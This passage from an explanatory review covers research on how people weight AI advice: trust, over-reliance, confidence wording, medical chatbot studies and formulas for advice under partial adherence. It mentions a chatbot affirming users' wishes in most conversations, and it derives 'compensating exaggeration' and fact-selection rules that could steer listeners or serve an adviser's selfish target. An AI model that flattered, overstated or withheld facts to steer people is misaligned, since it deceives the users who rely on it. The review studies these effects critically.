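Giving more weight to low scores than to high ones can bias decisions even when the advice is unbiased. Suppose an expert initially scores every company 50 out of 100, and an AI scores half of them 80 and half 20. If the expert moves 40% of the way toward the low scores and ignores the high ones, the final scores are 38 for half of the companies and 50 for the rest. The expert's average falls from 50 to 44, although the AI's average was 50. The overall WOA would be 0.2, which hides the difference between 0.4 for the low scores and 0 for the high ones. A designer who made all of the advice more forceful would make the expert even more pessimistic.

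### Do people discount chatbots?

Unlike the statistical models in the earlier studies, a chatbot can answer objections and adapt to the person's circumstances. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants knew which kind of adviser they had.

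Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet average donations were about £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence that the chatbot had no effect is fairly weak, so it could have reduced donations by a few pounds.

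The conversations help explain the result. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much to donate, it chose the full £97 in all 20 trials. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged only £37, almost the same as the £36 average for human advisers. It also affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would weigh identical advice from the two sources, though it does show that an adviser can get much better ratings without changing what people do.

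The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 UK residents for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and two to three weeks later about 75% of this group reported having followed its advice. The figure was above 60% even for high-stakes recommendations. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small effect in the direction that the capability-personalisation account predicts.

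At follow-up, the well-being of people who had received advice on personal problems was no different from that of a control group who had talked to the chatbot about hobbies. People who followed the chatbot's advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobbies group, so the advice on personal problems may not have been the cause.

Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of algorithm aversion, but they had no human advisers for comparison. They also relied on people's own reports, which may overstate how much advice people followed. In the hobbies group, 59.5% also reported following advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so a high rate of following advice doesn't mean that people follow anything they hear.

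### When people trust the machine too much

Experiments with known right answers can show whether this trust is deserved. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people hard two-option questions about physics, probability and logic, then had them discuss five with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, though Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive.

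The questions were deliberately difficult. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them catch a false argument. People who consult an assistant because they don't know the answer are in a similar position. In another experiment that did include feedback, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

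Feedback helped people avoid a useless adviser here, but in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies it led them to avoid a good one. People who see only a few mistakes may struggle to tell whether an adviser is bad or is imperfect but still better than they are.

Over-reliance and excessive caution can also occur in the same people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's correct answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of cases where the model was wrong.

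The physicians passed up 61 of 171 useful corrections and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The two failure rates are almost equal, but the physicians lost more correct answers through excessive caution than through over-reliance, because when only one of the two, physician or model, was right, it was usually the model.

When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, against 34% otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time, against 92% otherwise. The figures for wrong advice rest on just 23 and 25 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the gap. Still, an explanation that makes good advice more persuasive may also make bad advice more persuasive.

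Users can rely on an assistant too much even when they seem to question it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that planted false information in a model's answers and measured how far it influenced participants' finished work. Participants who over-relied on the model sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions but then accepted the answer. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the response.

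### No single correction for the machine discount

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an average improvement of 0.55. They suggest, for example, telling users how many other people found the algorithm useful. That could help the national security professionals, but it would be a poor idea for Jones and colleagues' participants, who already believed a model that was always wrong.

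Whether it helps to push people to accept AI advice more often depends on who is right when they and the AI disagree. If Chanda and colleagues' physicians had accepted advice, right or wrong, ten percentage points more often, they would have gained about 17 correct answers and lost about 5. The same push would do more harm than good with a model that was wrong in most such disagreements.

A designer can't assume that users will discount an assistant's advice because it comes from a machine. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, people gave AI and human advice nearly equal weight, and many chatbot users already give the chatbot's advice too much weight. The designer has to measure how the particular users respond to advice on the particular task, separately for good and bad advice.

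## How do people misread or reshape the advice they accept?

People can take advice seriously and still act on something other than what the adviser meant. They may follow it on the wrong occasions, misjudge how sure the adviser was, or forget the one suggestion that mattered. The weight of advice (WOA) can't be used to detect these problems because it doesn't measure whether people understood the advice.

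### One weight for every prediction

Suppose an algorithm gives a shop manager sales forecasts for two products. For the first, it correctly forecasts 100 units, while the manager's own guess is 80. For the second, it also forecasts 100, but the manager knows that a local festival will add 60 sales, so the true figure is 160. The festival is private information, a relevant fact that the person being advised knows and the adviser doesn't. The manager again underestimates ordinary demand and guesses 80 + 60 = 140.

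A manager who always moves halfway to the algorithm ends with estimates of 90 and 120, which are off by 10 and 40. The WOA of 0.5 is too low for the first product and too high for the second. Persuading this manager to trust the algorithm more wouldn't solve the problem, because at a WOA of 0.8 the first error shrinks to 4 but the second grows to 52.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe naive advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with an algorithm's and use the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction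 error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, people learned which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, perhaps because people could tell what the algorithm had left out. In the shop example, the manager needs to know whether the forecast already includes the festival. If it does, adding 60 counts the festival twice. If the algorithm uses only past sales, price and season, the manager knows that the festival is missing and that the forecast needs no change when there isn't one.

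In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to stop averaging and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. The manager who works this way starts at the algorithm's 100, adds 60 for the festival and gets 160. No average of 100 and the manager's own guess of 140 could reach 160, because that guess combines a useful fact about the festival with a poor estimate of ordinary demand. Adjusting the forecast uses the fact without the poor estimate.

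Eliminating an increase of 20% to 61% would cut total error by 17% to 38%, so the two remedies seem to remove much of the error that naive weighting adds. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. People must also judge the size of the adjustment well. If the festival adds only 10 sales, a manager who adds 60 would have done better to leave the forecast alone.

### What readers take "possible" to mean

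Assistants often express confidence in words, and the reader has to guess what probability the words stand for. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to give each of eleven such expressions a number from 0 to 100, then compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and nearly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37.

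Individuals differ widely from the human average for "possible", with some putting it near 0% and others near 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. If an assistant calls both a tumour and an equally common but harmless condition "possible", a patient may therefore think the tumour is more likely.

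Phrasing the same claim positively or negatively can also change its meaning. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their average values would add up to 100. In Petridis and colleagues' figures, they add up to about 96 for the models but only 85 for people. If someone hears that a treatment is "unlikely to fail" and subtracts the chance of failure from 100, they would rate its chance of success 15 points higher than someone who hears that it is "likely to work".

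These comparisons concern words on their own, but users read them in answers that may be right or wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values people give to 115 expressions and used them to score answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the words separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of maths problems, they did worse than chance, so a reader would have done better picking answers at random than trusting the more confident ones.

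Duan and colleagues then calculated new values for each model, based on how often its answers were right when it used each expression. Software can use these values to interpret the model, but people will still read the words in their ordinary sense. A developer could instead use the values to have the assistant choose the expression that readers will understand as its actual success rate.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

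*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's confidence from what it writes. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to the answer, which users don't normally see.

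When comparing a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, the model's probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

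Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. If users rate convincing-sounding answers more highly, a developer who follows those ratings could easily end up with longer explanations that are no more informative.

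Readers trusted an answer most when it began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues varied these openings regardless of the model's actual confidence. When they analysed only the cases where the opening happened to match the model's confidence, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

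However, readers' own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The warning would be more useful to an expert, or to someone who can ask one.

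Matching the words to the model's confidence also helps only as far as that confidence is calibrated, meaning that claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that current models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An assistant that reports this confidence unchanged will mislead people most on hard questions, where they most need help. A designer might deliberately alter the stated confidence to offset how people respond to it, but that is a separate task from making it accurate and easy to understand.

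Experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) give developers little reason to worry that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore advice. Participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, they tended to choose the adviser's more often when it came with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure with a stated probability, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

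The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether the interval was 75% or 95%, even though the 95% interval is 1.7 times as wide if forecast errors follow a bell curve. People may take an interval as a sign of a careful adviser without making much use of the range itself. If so, adding an interval would make poor forecasts more persuasive too.

### How medical advice gets lost in conversation

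In a conversation, the user must supply the facts that an answer depends on as well as interpret the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios such as a student who suddenly develops a very severe headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions that led to their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

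The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots and searched every conversation for the conditions the chatbot mentioned. These checks show where the correct answers were lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
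| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition to the participant. Most of the loss, at least another 34 points, came between the conversation and the participant's final answer, after the chatbot had said something useful.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information that the chatbot needed, and the participant later mentioned further symptoms in only seven of those. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

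The second loss arose partly because participants had to choose among suggestions. On average, the chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants were hardly better than chance at recognising correct suggestions. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did much better with a model's help, but they had medical training and saw the model's answer to a complete question.

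Participants who used chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. On their own, the chatbots were weaker at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions. They chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, so there was less good advice for participants to lose.

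Ordinary tests of the chatbots would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer who tunes an assistant on simulated users may therefore overlook real users' problems while fixing ones they don't have.

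The conversations took place between August and October 2024. Today's models are much stronger and could reduce the first loss by asking better questions, but *MentalHospital* (2026), which tested 12 language models in simulated psychiatric consultations, suggests that interviewing remains a weakness. The best models scored higher than human experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and choice of treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower for professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). The patients were simulated here too, so real ones might be harder or easier to interview. Better medical knowledge alone would do little to reduce the second loss, because participants discarded correct suggestions they had already received. An assistant might help more by clearly naming the most probable condition and saying what to do about it than by offering a longer list.

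### When readers ignore why they were shown a fact

When an assistant shortens its list, readers interpret the omissions differently. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that has many facts about a case but shows a person only a few. A naive reader takes those facts at face value and fills in the rest from general knowledge. A sophisticated reader knows how the algorithm selects facts and also draws conclusions from the selection.

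Suppose a house has damp, subsidence or neither, each with a probability of one third, and never both. An algorithm that can show only one fact mentions a defect if there is one and otherwise stays silent. When it stays silent, a sophisticated reader concludes that the house is sound, but a naive reader still gives each defect a one-in-three chance. Telling the naive reader "no damp" would be truthful but slightly harmful, because they would rule out damp and raise their estimate of the chance of subsidence to one half, increasing their total squared error from 2/9 to 1/4.

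Advice can mislead readers much more when it relies on them to interpret why certain facts were chosen. In an example adapted from Guo and Spiess, a new boiler adds either 0 or 1 (in thousands of pounds) to a house's value, and an extension adds either 0 or 9. The four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can state only one of the two figures. It states the boiler's figure if the total is odd and the extension's if the total is even.

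A reader who knows this rule can always work out both figures. If the algorithm reports that the boiler adds 1, the total must be odd, so the extension adds 0. A naive reader given the same report guesses that the extension adds 4.5, halfway between 0 and 9. The naive reader's average squared error under this rule is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always reported the extension's figure. This gap grows without limit as the maximum the extension can add increases.

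Sophisticated readers also lose out when they get advice designed for naive readers, because they miss the extra information that a cleverer rule would have conveyed. But in the model, sophisticated readers who understand the rule do at least as well as naive readers given the same advice. Designing for naive readers is therefore safer when the designer doesn't know which kind to expect.

Choosing which facts to show is easier when the reader is naive, because a computer can find the best few by trying every small combination. Guo and Spiess prove that for a sophisticated reader the problem is NP-hard even if the algorithm may show only one fact, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

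When the facts are independent and each is either true or false, the best fact to show a naive reader is the one that would surprise them most. If 2% of houses share a driveway, a buyer who isn't told that this house does will be almost completely wrong about it, with a squared error of 0.96. Leaving out a fact that is true of half of all houses leads to a squared error of only 0.25. An algorithm that had to show the same fact for every house would choose the second one, because so few houses share a driveway.

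Guo and Spiess tested this kind of selection on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. The algorithm could show a simulated naive reader any of 43 characteristics of a home, but not its value. The reader knew how the characteristics usually go together and had to estimate the value and the characteristics that were not shown. The score gives half its weight to errors about the value and half to errors about the other characteristics, and equals 1 for a reader who sees nothing.

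| Characteristics shown | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.385 |
| One chosen for each home | 0.392 |
| Ten chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 |
| As many as help, typically 25 | 0.132 |

One well-chosen characteristic was almost as useful as a standard list of ten, and ten characteristics chosen by the algorithm left less error than all 43. A reader who sees all 43 makes no mistakes about the characteristics, so their only error is in estimating the home's value, which the characteristics only partly explain. The algorithm knew each home's value when it chose what to show. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 but its full description would suggest $340,000. By leaving out the small plot and the old heating system, the algorithm might bring the reader's estimate up to $390,000, although the reader would then be wrong about the plot and the heating.

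Guo and Spiess attribute the result to minor characteristics that add noise to the reader's estimate of the value, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the reader understands the housing market correctly, hiding true facts can improve their estimates on average only if the choice of facts depends on the value. An assistant that knew only the same 43 characteristics would lose this advantage. Real buyers might still prefer ten facts to 43 because they have limited time and attention, but the simulated reader had no such limits.

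No human readers took part, and Guo and Spiess expect real people to fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. Trying to interpret the selection can also backfire. On the real housing data, a simulated sophisticated reader shown three chosen characteristics did slightly worse than the naive one (0.264 against 0.249, where lower is better), probably because the statistical model behind its reasoning fit the data poorly. The real judges in Yaniv and colleagues' experiment on spurious consensus behaved much like naive readers when opinions picked for their agreement reassured them.

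## How would one calculate the best advice for someone who follows only part of it?

An adviser who can predict how a judge will respond can start from the answer the judge ought to reach and work back to the advice that would lead there. Suppose the judge always moves a fixed fraction w of the way from a first estimate x to the advice a, so that w is the weight of advice (WOA). The final answer is x + w(a − x). Setting this equal to a target t and solving for a gives the compensation formula:

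a = x + (t − x) / w

For the judge who starts at 60 and moves 30% of the way toward the advice, the advice that leads to 100 is 60 + 40/0.3, or about 193. An adviser who believes the answer is 100 but says 193 is using compensating exaggeration, which means stating advice more strongly than one believes it so that a discounting listener ends near the truth. Both this formula and the version below for a mixed audience are derived from an assumed response rather than from experimental findings.

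### What the adviser has to know

The formula is sensitive to mistakes about w. If the judge moves 60% of the way, advice of 193 takes them to 140, which is as far from 100 as their first estimate. Any weight above 0.6 makes the advice worse than no advice. Overestimating w does less harm. A judge who moves only 15% of the way ends at 80, which is still closer to 100 than their first estimate.

Reporting the true value of 100 is safer, because a judge who moves any part of the way toward it ends up closer to the truth. It also leads to a more accurate final estimate than advising 193 once the judge's actual weight on the advice exceeds about 0.46, slightly less than the average for advisers described as high in quality. A designer who measured a weight of 0.3 and then described the assistant more impressively could therefore do worse by advising 193 than by reporting 100.

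The adviser must also know the judge's initial estimate. If the correct answer is 100 and the judge moves 30% of the way toward the advice, an adviser who assumes the judge starts at 60 would say 193. But if the judge actually starts at 90, that advice takes them to 121, while saying 100 would have taken them to 93. An adviser who can only guess the initial estimates of a whole group can correct the error its members share, but not their individual errors. If half the group starts at 60 and half at 140, their average is already correct, so there is no shared error to correct.

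The target is a further difficulty. An adviser who sets t equal to their own estimate leaves the judge exactly on that estimate, and whatever the judge knew is lost. Suppose instead that the best possible weight on the adviser's estimate s is w*. The judge ought to end at x + w*(s − x), and the advice that gets them there is:

a = x + (w* / w)(s − x)

If judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, w* is 0.5, and the advice for the judge at 60 is then 127 instead of 193. A judge who already uses the right weight needs no correction, because w*/w is 1. If a judge gives the advice a weight of 0.8 when 0.5 would be best, then under the formula the adviser should understate and say 85. But calculating w* requires knowing how good the judge's own information is. An algorithm with no data on the shop manager's festival can't work out how much weight its forecast deserves.

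### An audience with different weights

In a real audience, some people keep their own estimate, some switch to the adviser's and some compromise. If they all start at x and the adviser must give them all the same number, the advice can be written as x + k(t − x), where t is the true value and k is the factor by which the adviser stretches the gap between x and t. Advice that states the true value has k = 1, and advice that compensates for a single judge who moves a fraction w of the way toward it has k = 1/w.

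A person with weight w ends with an error of (t − x)(1 − kw). Squaring this and averaging over the audience gives:

average squared error = (t − x)² × (1 − 2k E[w] + k² E[w²])

Here E[w] is the average weight and E[w²] is the average of the squared weights. The error is smallest when:

k = E[w] / E[w²]

Suppose 40% of people ignore the advice, 20% adopt it fully and 40% move halfway towards it. The average WOA is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the average squared WOA is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3, so the best factor is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. A designer who treated everyone as having the average WOA would use 1/0.4, or 2.5. The table shows where each group ends if everyone starts at 60 and the target is 100.

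| Advice | Factor | Ignore (40%) | Go halfway (40%) | Adopt (20%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 1 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 800 |
| 113 | 1.33 | 60 | 87 | 113 | 747 |
| 160 | 2.5 | 60 | 110 | 160 | 1,400 |

The best exaggeration improves on telling the truth by only 7%, while correcting for the average weight of advice (WOA) loses most of the benefit of giving advice at all. The loss comes from the people who adopt 160, because they weren't discounting the advice in the first place.

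Of the remaining error of 747, 640 comes from people who ignore the advice, so changing the recommended number cannot reduce that part. An adviser who knew each person's type could tell the compromisers 140 and the adopters 100, which would eliminate the other 107. Getting the people who ignore advice to listen, such as by giving a good explanation, could reduce the error much more than adjusting the number.

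If everyone either ignores the advice or adopts it fully, the best advice is the plain truth. Every weight w is then 0 or 1, so w² = w, E[w²] = E[w], and the best factor k is 1. More generally, if all weights lie between 0 and 1, k lies between 1 and 1/E[w], and it gets closer to 1 as people cluster at the two extremes.

In the earlier example of a typical mix, 45% of judges decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 45% compromise at 0.45. The best factor for this mix is 1.58, which leaves an average squared error of 834, compared with 938 for plain truth. Correcting by the average WOA of 0.30 leaves an error of 1,742, which is worse than giving no advice. Correcting by the average is worse than giving no advice whenever the standard deviation of the weights is larger than their average.

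Even the small gain from exaggerating depends on measuring performance by squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. If the designer measures the average size of the mistakes instead, advising any number from 100 to 140 gives the audience in the table the same average mistake of 24.

Economists reached a similar rule for central banks, which also choose an action without knowing how strongly it will work. The rule, which *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) credits William Brainard with formalising in 1967, is to work out the best response as if there were no uncertainty, then do less. To illustrate the idea, the Banque de France cites Jerome Powell, who as chair of the US Federal Reserve compared it to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength. The economist Alan Blinder thought the principle wise but admitted that it does not hold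 in every model. For advice, doing less means multiplying the truth by less than 1/E[w], which can still overstate it.

The derivation also assumes that listeners never learn to correct for the exaggeration, and that the weight a person gives advice stays the same however far the advice is from their own view. Experiments show that people give distant advice less weight.

### When the listener may also ask another AI

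An employee might receive a forecast from the company's system and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri work out what the company's system should say if it can predict the chatbot's answer but not whether the employee will ask. The employee again weights each source by how precise it seems, and the adviser minimises the expected squared distance between the final answer and the target. With t for the target, x for the employee's prior belief and s for the chatbot's answer, the theorem gives:

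best advice = t + (t − x)/A + Δ(t − s)

The first term is the target. The second corrects for the employee's prior belief. A is how precise the employee thinks the adviser is relative to that belief. Without the chatbot, w is A/(1 + A), so the first two terms together are the compensation formula, which gives 193 in the usual example.

The third term moves the advice away from the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot is likely to say 80 when the target is 100, the adviser goes higher to offset it. Liu and Sinchaisri call this counteraction, and its strength is:

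Δ = (1 + 1/A) × pR / ((1 − p)(1 + R)² + p)

Here p is the probability that the employee asks the chatbot. R is relative trust, the chatbot's weight divided by the combined weight of the adviser and the employee's own belief. Suppose p is one half, the chatbot says 80, and the other numbers are as before. The theorem then gives these results:

| Chatbot's weight when asked | R | Added to 193 | Expected squared error left |
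|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 3 | 1 |
| 33% | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 1 | 13 | 40 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 | 123 |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | 160 |

Counteraction is strongest at intermediate trust, because there is little to offset when the employee gives the chatbot little weight, and offsetting hardly works when they give it nearly all the weight. At a chatbot weight of 90%, adding 10 to the advice moves an employee who asks the chatbot by only 0.3, but moves one who doesn't ask by 3. The adviser would make the second employee's answer worse while barely improving the first's. Counteraction peaks at R = 1/√(1 − p), which is 1.41 here, or a chatbot weight of 59%. The peak shifts to higher chatbot weights as employees become more likely to ask the chatbot, because the adviser then has less need to consider those who don't.

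Some error remains because the adviser must give the same number whether or not the employee asks the chatbot. In the row where the chatbot gets half the weight, the advice is 207. An employee who doesn't ask ends at 104 and one who does ends at 92, so neither ends at 100. The error would disappear if the adviser knew that the employee always asks or never does. The error is largest at p = 1 − 1/(R + 2), which is two thirds when R is 1. If the adviser can predict the chatbot's answer only roughly, the best advice uses the expected answer in place of s, and the unpredictable part adds to the error.

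Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game suggests realistic values for the formula. When participants saw forecasts from both the organisation's AI and a personal AI, they gave the organisation's AI a weight of 0.37, the personal AI 0.28 and their own forecast 0.35. This makes R about 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.60. If half of the participants consulted the personal AI, the best counteraction would be about a quarter of the gap between the target and the personal AI's answer.

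Participants differed greatly in how often they consulted the personal AI. In ten rounds they had to type a code quickly to see its advice, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 obtained it neither time, 12 once and 29 both times. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it each time, about 34 would have done so exactly once. An adviser with a record of each person's habits could therefore predict whether that person will consult it much better than an adviser that knows only the average rate. This could remove some of the error that comes from not knowing who will see the advice.

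Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser who faces a penalty for departing from some benchmark. They use the penalty to represent things like effort and friction within an organisation, but the same formula can represent a preference for accurate advice. Suppose the benchmark is the adviser's real estimate of 100, the employee has no chatbot, and a squared error in the advice counts as much as a squared error in the decision. The best advice then falls from 193 to 108, and the employee ends at 74. The adviser exaggerates less because each unit of exaggeration makes the advice one unit less accurate but moves the employee only 0.3 units.

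The theorem does not require the target to be true. Liu and Sinchaisri allow the target to be an institution's own objective, and an adviser who wanted, for selfish reasons, the employee to end on 150 would use the same formula.

### Choices with no halfway point

Many recommendations are for actions, and a person can't go 30% of the way toward an operation. The adherence level, written θ, then takes the place of w. For a single choice, the expected result is:

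θ × (value of the recommended action) + (1 − θ) × (value of the usual action)

If θ is the same for every recommendation, the adviser can't do better than recommend the best action, because that maximizes the first term whatever θ is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this also holds for a series of unconnected decisions, such as treating patients who arrive independently. Truthful advice is therefore best in these cases, as it is for people who either ignore an estimate or adopt it.

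The result changes if people are more willing to follow some recommendations than others. Suppose a daily run would be worth 10 to someone and a daily walk 7, while their present routine is worth 2. There is a 30% chance they would follow advice to run and an 80% chance they would follow advice to walk. Recommending the run has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and recommending the walk has an expected value of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. The adviser should recommend the walk, even though the run would be better for the person if they did it.

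*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states the problem in a general form that covers cars, thermostats and irrigation. A response model gives the probability of each action the person might take, given the recommendation and the situation. The adviser uses those probabilities to calculate the expected cost of each possible recommendation, then picks the one with the lowest. For example, a driver told to keep a certain acceleration may choose a slightly different one, so the calculation uses the cost of the acceleration the driver actually chooses.

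### Being accurate where the user will listen

People may also accept advice only when the adviser seems confident. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. The user gains 1 for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and solving the problem costs λ in effort. Someone who solves it correctly with probability q, and who takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, should accept the answer when:

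confidence ≥ q − λ/(1 + β)

For a user who is always right when they make the effort, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the user ignores the answer, so the AI's accuracy makes no difference. Bansal and colleagues therefore propose training the AI to maximise team utility, the value of the final decisions minus a penalty for the user's effort.

Suppose one AI is 74% accurate on every case and displays that figure. The user solves every case alone, for a team utility of 0.5. A second AI is 95% accurate on half the cases and 50% accurate on the other half, and displays the correct figure for each. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 72.5%, but the user can accept its answers on the first half. Those cases have a utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 each and the others 0.5, so the average rises to 0.7.

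Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial datasets and four real ones, about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. For each, they trained a simple linear model and a small neural network, first for accuracy and then for expected team utility. On the hospital data, the linear model's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, and its expected team utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But utility calculated from the right and wrong decisions that would actually result fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This second measure fell for both kinds of model on all four real datasets.

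The training measure gives a model credit for the probability it assigns to the right answer. If the user accepts a right answer, the model scores 0.6 if it was 80% confident and 0.98 if it was 99% confident, although the user gains 1 either way. A model can therefore raise its score without producing more good decisions. Bansal and colleagues found the same mismatch in an exhaustive search of simpler models, so it was not just a failure of the training procedure. For four of the six datasets, the search also found models that did better on the user's actual gains, mostly by small margins.

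The experiment supports the argument that accuracy is the wrong target, but it also shows that using a plausible formula for the right target can make decisions worse. It used a simulated user rather than real people. The simulated user was perfectly rational and trusted the AI's stated confidence. Real users don't always do so, and that trust is misplaced when the model is overconfident.

On one of the credit datasets, the retrained linear model learned to make uncertain predictions in every case, which left every decision to the user. When the user was always right, this worked slightly better than the more accurate model's advice.

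### When one recommendation depends on the next

Partial adherence matters most when an early step is worth taking only if the person also follows later advice. Suppose a patient with a bad knee can take painkillers, which are worth 5, or have an operation, which is worth 10 if they then do months of exercises and 0 if they don't. Without advice, this patient would take painkillers, and if they had the operation, they would skip the exercises.

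An adviser who assumes full adherence recommends the operation and then the exercises. If the patient follows each recommendation with probability θ, independently of the other, they have the operation and do the exercises with probability θ². They stay on painkillers with probability 1 − θ. The expected value is:

10θ² + 5(1 − θ)

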